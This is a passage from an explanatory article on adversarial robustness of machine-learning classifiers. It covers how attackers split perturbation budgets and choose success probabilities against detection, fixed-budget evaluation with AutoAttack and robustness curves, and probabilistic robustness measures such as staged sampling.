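An attacker with several inputs may have a limit on the total change instead of on the change to each input. If the total reduction for the two emails is 5, splitting it equally gives an average success probability of 83%. Choosing the reductions so that both emails have the same success probability gives 89%, but equalising the probabilities doesn't always give a higher average.

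| Total reduction | Equal split | Equal α | Everything on the easier email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 89% | 51% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 31% | 43% |

With a total of 1.5, equalising α is the worst of the three. It applies the entire reduction to the harder email, raising its success probability from 2% to 31%, which is the easier email's success probability with no change.

To see why, write $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the two reductions and $B$ for their total. The attacker wants to maximise

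$$\Phi(\delta_1-2)+\Phi(\delta_2-0.5) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_1+\delta_2=B,\quad \delta_1,\delta_2\ge 0.$$

Moving a small amount $h$ of the reduction from the second email to the first changes the sum by about $h\,[\varphi(\delta_1-2)-\varphi(\delta_2-0.5)]$, where φ is the normal density, the slope of Φ. If the two slopes differ, the attacker can increase the sum by moving some of the reduction to the email with the steeper slope. So at the best division, either the slopes are equal or one email gets nothing.

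The density is symmetric, so the slopes are equal if both emails are the same distance past the expected threshold and so have equal α. They are also equal if one email is as far past the threshold as the other is short of it, but this happens only at a total of 2.5, where every division gives 50%. Equalising is the best division above a success probability of 50%, because each further step adds less than the one before. Below 50%, each step adds more, so concentrating on one email is better.

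The attacker therefore has to equalise the gain in success probability per unit of change across inputs, then compare the result with the corner solutions, which leave some inputs unchanged. The comparison is unnecessary if returns always diminish. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example from dividing a security budget, in which spending $x$ on a task brings a benefit of $A(1-e^{-\kappa x})$. Every task that gets money then has the same marginal benefit at the optimum, and this condition is enough to find it. Attack success usually follows an S-shaped curve instead, so the condition can also hold at the worst division.

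Corner solutions matter even more with many inputs. Suppose an attacker can lower the scores of 100 emails, all scoring 7, by a total of 100 points. Lowering every email by one point gives each a 16% chance of success. Lowering 35 of them by 2.86 points each and leaving the other 65 alone gives each altered email an 80% chance, and the average over all 100 is 30%. The best success probability for the altered emails is about 81%, where the average gain per point of reduction is highest. The attacker doesn't need to choose α in advance here, because the limit on the total reduction determines it.

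Equal α is also not quite optimal if the attacker knows more about some inputs than others. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the email scoring 7 but only 0.5 for the one scoring 5.5. Near the threshold, an extra point of reduction then raises the second email's success probability more than the first's. With a total of 4.27, the best division gives success probabilities of 84% and 94%, an average of 89.0%, while equal α gives 88.1%. The gain is small, so computing a separate intensity for every input is a reasonable approximation when the chosen α is high. Gubri recommends doing this after finding that the intensities varied widely on Spambase.

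Some existing attacks already share a budget among inputs. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) attacks neural networks that learn trading strategies, and treats the change to each simulated price path as a size multiplied by a direction. The sizes can differ as long as their power mean, $(\frac1N\sum_n \text{size}_n^p)^{1/p}$, equals the budget. With $p=1$ this limits the total, as with the emails, and with a larger $p$, concentrating the change on a few paths uses more of the budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) collects candidate changes for every data point and then weights them under a shared constraint. Both maximise the expected loss rather than the probability of an error.

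A defender can limit the accuracy lost to an attack, however the attacker divides a total perturbation budget among the inputs. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) let the attacker choose a different perturbation size for every input, provided the average is at most ε. They prove that if the defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input, accuracy can fall by at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$. When ε = σ, this bound is 38 percentage points.

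### Choosing α

An attacker who has to set α needs to know what success is worth, what failure costs, and how likely it is that someone notices the change. Let success be worth $V$ and failure cost $L$, both measured in units of perturbation. If a perturbation of size δ succeeds with probability $p$, the expected gain is

$$Vp - L(1-p) - \delta = (V+L)\,p - L - \delta.$$

The best δ depends only on the sum $V+L$, so avoiding a loss counts as much as gaining the same amount. For the email scoring 7, an attacker who values success at 5.7 and loses nothing by failing should choose α = 90%, as before. If they would also lose 31.8 by failing, they should choose 99%. The expected gain then falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and if the loss from failing were large enough, it would be better not to attack.

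Studies of attacks often ignore the consequences of failure. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises the common assumption that a query that triggers the defender's system is no worse for the attacker than one that doesn't. In intrusion detection or content moderation, a flagged query can lead to rate limits, a block or a human review. Stealthier attacks need only a few hundred flagged queries, but the paper argues that even this many are plenty to alert a defender. An attacker who must avoid being flagged can choose a high α instead of trying repeatedly.

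A higher α usually requires a larger change, which someone is more likely to notice. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) defines the probability of damage as the probability that an attack fools the model and goes undetected. This probability can be much lower than α. Suppose the largest reduction that the spammer can make without a reader noticing is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, independently of the filter's threshold. After a reduction of δ, the email scoring 7 gets past both the filter and the reader with probability $\Phi(\delta-2)\,\Phi(5-\delta)$.

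| α | Reduction | Chance of getting past the filter and the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 3.28 | 86% |
| 93% | 3.5 | 87% |
| 99% | 4.33 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 5.09 | 46% |

The best success probability against the filter, α, is about 93%. Setting α to 99.9% is worse than setting it to 50%, because the reader will probably notice the change required for 99.9%.

A fixed budget makes sense if detection is all or nothing. For example, if no reader notices a reduction of up to 4, every reader notices a larger one, and the reduction has no other drawback, the attacker should use exactly 4. Klemenc and Trittenbach call such a hard limit a "stark simplification" and say that a suitable one is hard to find and may not exist.

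How much α affects detection also depends on the attack. In the certifiable attack by Hong and colleagues, most of the perturbation is noise, so raising α hardly makes the perturbation easier to notice.

### Why evaluators keep fixed budgets

People who test defences rarely let an attacker choose the success probability α. They usually have access to the model, so a given change to a given input either works or doesn't. To get a probability between 0 and 1, they would have to assume what the attacker knows. Two laboratories with different assumptions would get different results for the same model, and a defender could make a model look stronger by assuming that attackers are very uncertain about it.

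With a fixed budget, laboratories only have to agree on a norm and a maximum perturbation size. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack at one budget per norm. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight brightness levels.

The disadvantage of a fixed budget is that the ranking of defences depends on its size. Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend the robustness curve, which shows the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly at every perturbation size. This curve is one minus the operating characteristic. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

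On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 71% of its predictions correct, and one trained against three norms kept 59%. At larger budgets, the second model does better. A model's overall score is the area under its curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best tested defence on every image. The two models score 59.5% and 60.4%, so the difference of 12 percentage points at a budget of 0.5 nearly disappears over the full range.

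Scionis and colleagues drew the curves by combining several minimum-perturbation attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They divided the queries among the attacks with a rule much like the one for the emails, repeatedly choosing the addition that improved the combination most per extra query. They built the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations estimated the full ℓ2 curve at least as well as AutoAttack for 12 of those 13 defences, and the full ℓ∞ curve for 10.

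At AutoAttack's own ℓ∞ budget, however, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, although the average difference was 0.2 percentage points. A fixed-budget attack is still a good choice if only one budget matters.

The curves can also save work, because more queries can only lower the estimated robustness. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new one without running more queries. But the combinations contain only attacks that use the model's gradients, so the curves may overstate the robustness of defences that hide or distort gradients. The summary score also depends on which other defences are in the comparison.

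With a curve, the tester must still decide which perturbation sizes matter. Klemenc and Trittenbach average, over all images, the probability that the smallest successful perturbation would go unnoticed. If that probability is 1 for perturbations of size up to ε and 0 for larger ones, the average equals the ordinary attack success rate at ε.

The weighted score was tested on four CIFAR-10 models with 200 images. The order of two models reversed between budgets, with attack success rates of 16% and 20% at 2/255 but 48% and 42% at 8/255. Their weighted scores were almost equal, at 0.44 and 0.43. There were no data on what people notice, so the average of the four models' curves was used as a substitute. The scores can therefore rank these models, but they aren't real probabilities of damage.

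### Probabilistic robustness

In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) apply a chance constraint to defence rather than attack. They argue that robustness to every possible input is too strong a requirement for practical networks, and ask instead that a network be robust with at least a stated probability when inputs come from a realistic, non-adversarial distribution.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already proposed estimating the probability of a violation, which for a classifier is

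$$\mathbb{P}_{X\sim p}\big(f(X)\ne y\big).$$

The distribution $p$ could, for example, be uniform over all images within a distance ε of the original. Later work defines probabilistic robustness as one minus the probability of a violation under $p$. The defender can accept a network if the probability of a violation is below a tolerable level, even when some violations exist.

These probabilities can be tiny, so simple random sampling may never find an error. Webb and colleagues split the problem into stages:

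1. Draw many random inputs and rank them by how close the network comes to an error.
2. Keep the closest tenth, copy them to restore the original number, and move the copies around at random without letting them get further from an error than the cut-off.
3. Repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs cause errors. Multiply the shares kept at each stage by the final share of errors.

The staged method needs about six stages for an error with a probability of one in a million. The researchers tested it on a small network for predicting collisions between cars, with 500 properties that exact methods had already checked. It found a violation for all 172 properties that could be violated. Simple sampling missed eight of these, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run took about 3 seconds with the staged method and 3 minutes with simple sampling.

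Probabilistic robustness resembles one minus α, but the perturbation is random rather than chosen to cause an error. Webb and colleagues warn that their measure may be unsuitable when there is "an explicit and effective adversary", because the errors an attacker would exploit may be too rare for random sampling to find. These errors may even have probability zero under $p$.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) modifies adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The method generates the altered images with noisy gradient steps and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. The table shows how far accuracy under random perturbations, at the largest scale tested, can diverge from accuracy under a standard gradient attack. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results come from different network architectures.

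| Training | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial | 77.0% | 45.8% | 59.0% | 24.0% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 80.6% | 32.5% | 67.1% | 17.3% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, the new method made the networks more reliable under random perturbations but easier to attack deliberately. Zhang and colleagues say this fits their theory, since the method gives less weight to the worst cases. This may be worthwhile for a defender concerned about noisy cameras. But Zhang and colleagues call the probability of an error under random perturbations the "attack success probability". This name is misleading, since an attacker who chooses the perturbation can succeed far more often.

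A closer counterpart to Gubri's problem would be a guarantee that no perturbation of size up to ε fools more than a share α of the models the defender might deploy. An attacker who knew only the distribution of those models would then need a perturbation larger than ε to succeed with probability above α. The guarantee would suit a defence like that of Song and colleagues, in which every car trains its own networks. Testing with known attacks could disprove the guarantee but not prove it, because a stronger attack might find a perturbation that fools more of the networks.
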